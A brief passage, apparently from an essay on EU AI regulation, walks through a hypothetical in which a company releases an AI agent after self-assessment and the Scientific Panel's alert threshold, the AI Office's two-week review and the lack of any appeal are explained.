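Under the EU's actual rules, the company could release the agent after doing its own assessment, without waiting for any of this. If the Scientific Panel then split in the same proportion, 40 of its 60 members would support an alert, which needs 31. The AI Office would have two weeks to open an investigation or close the alert. If it closed the alert, the agent would stay on sale, and the regulation gives the 40 members no way to appeal.
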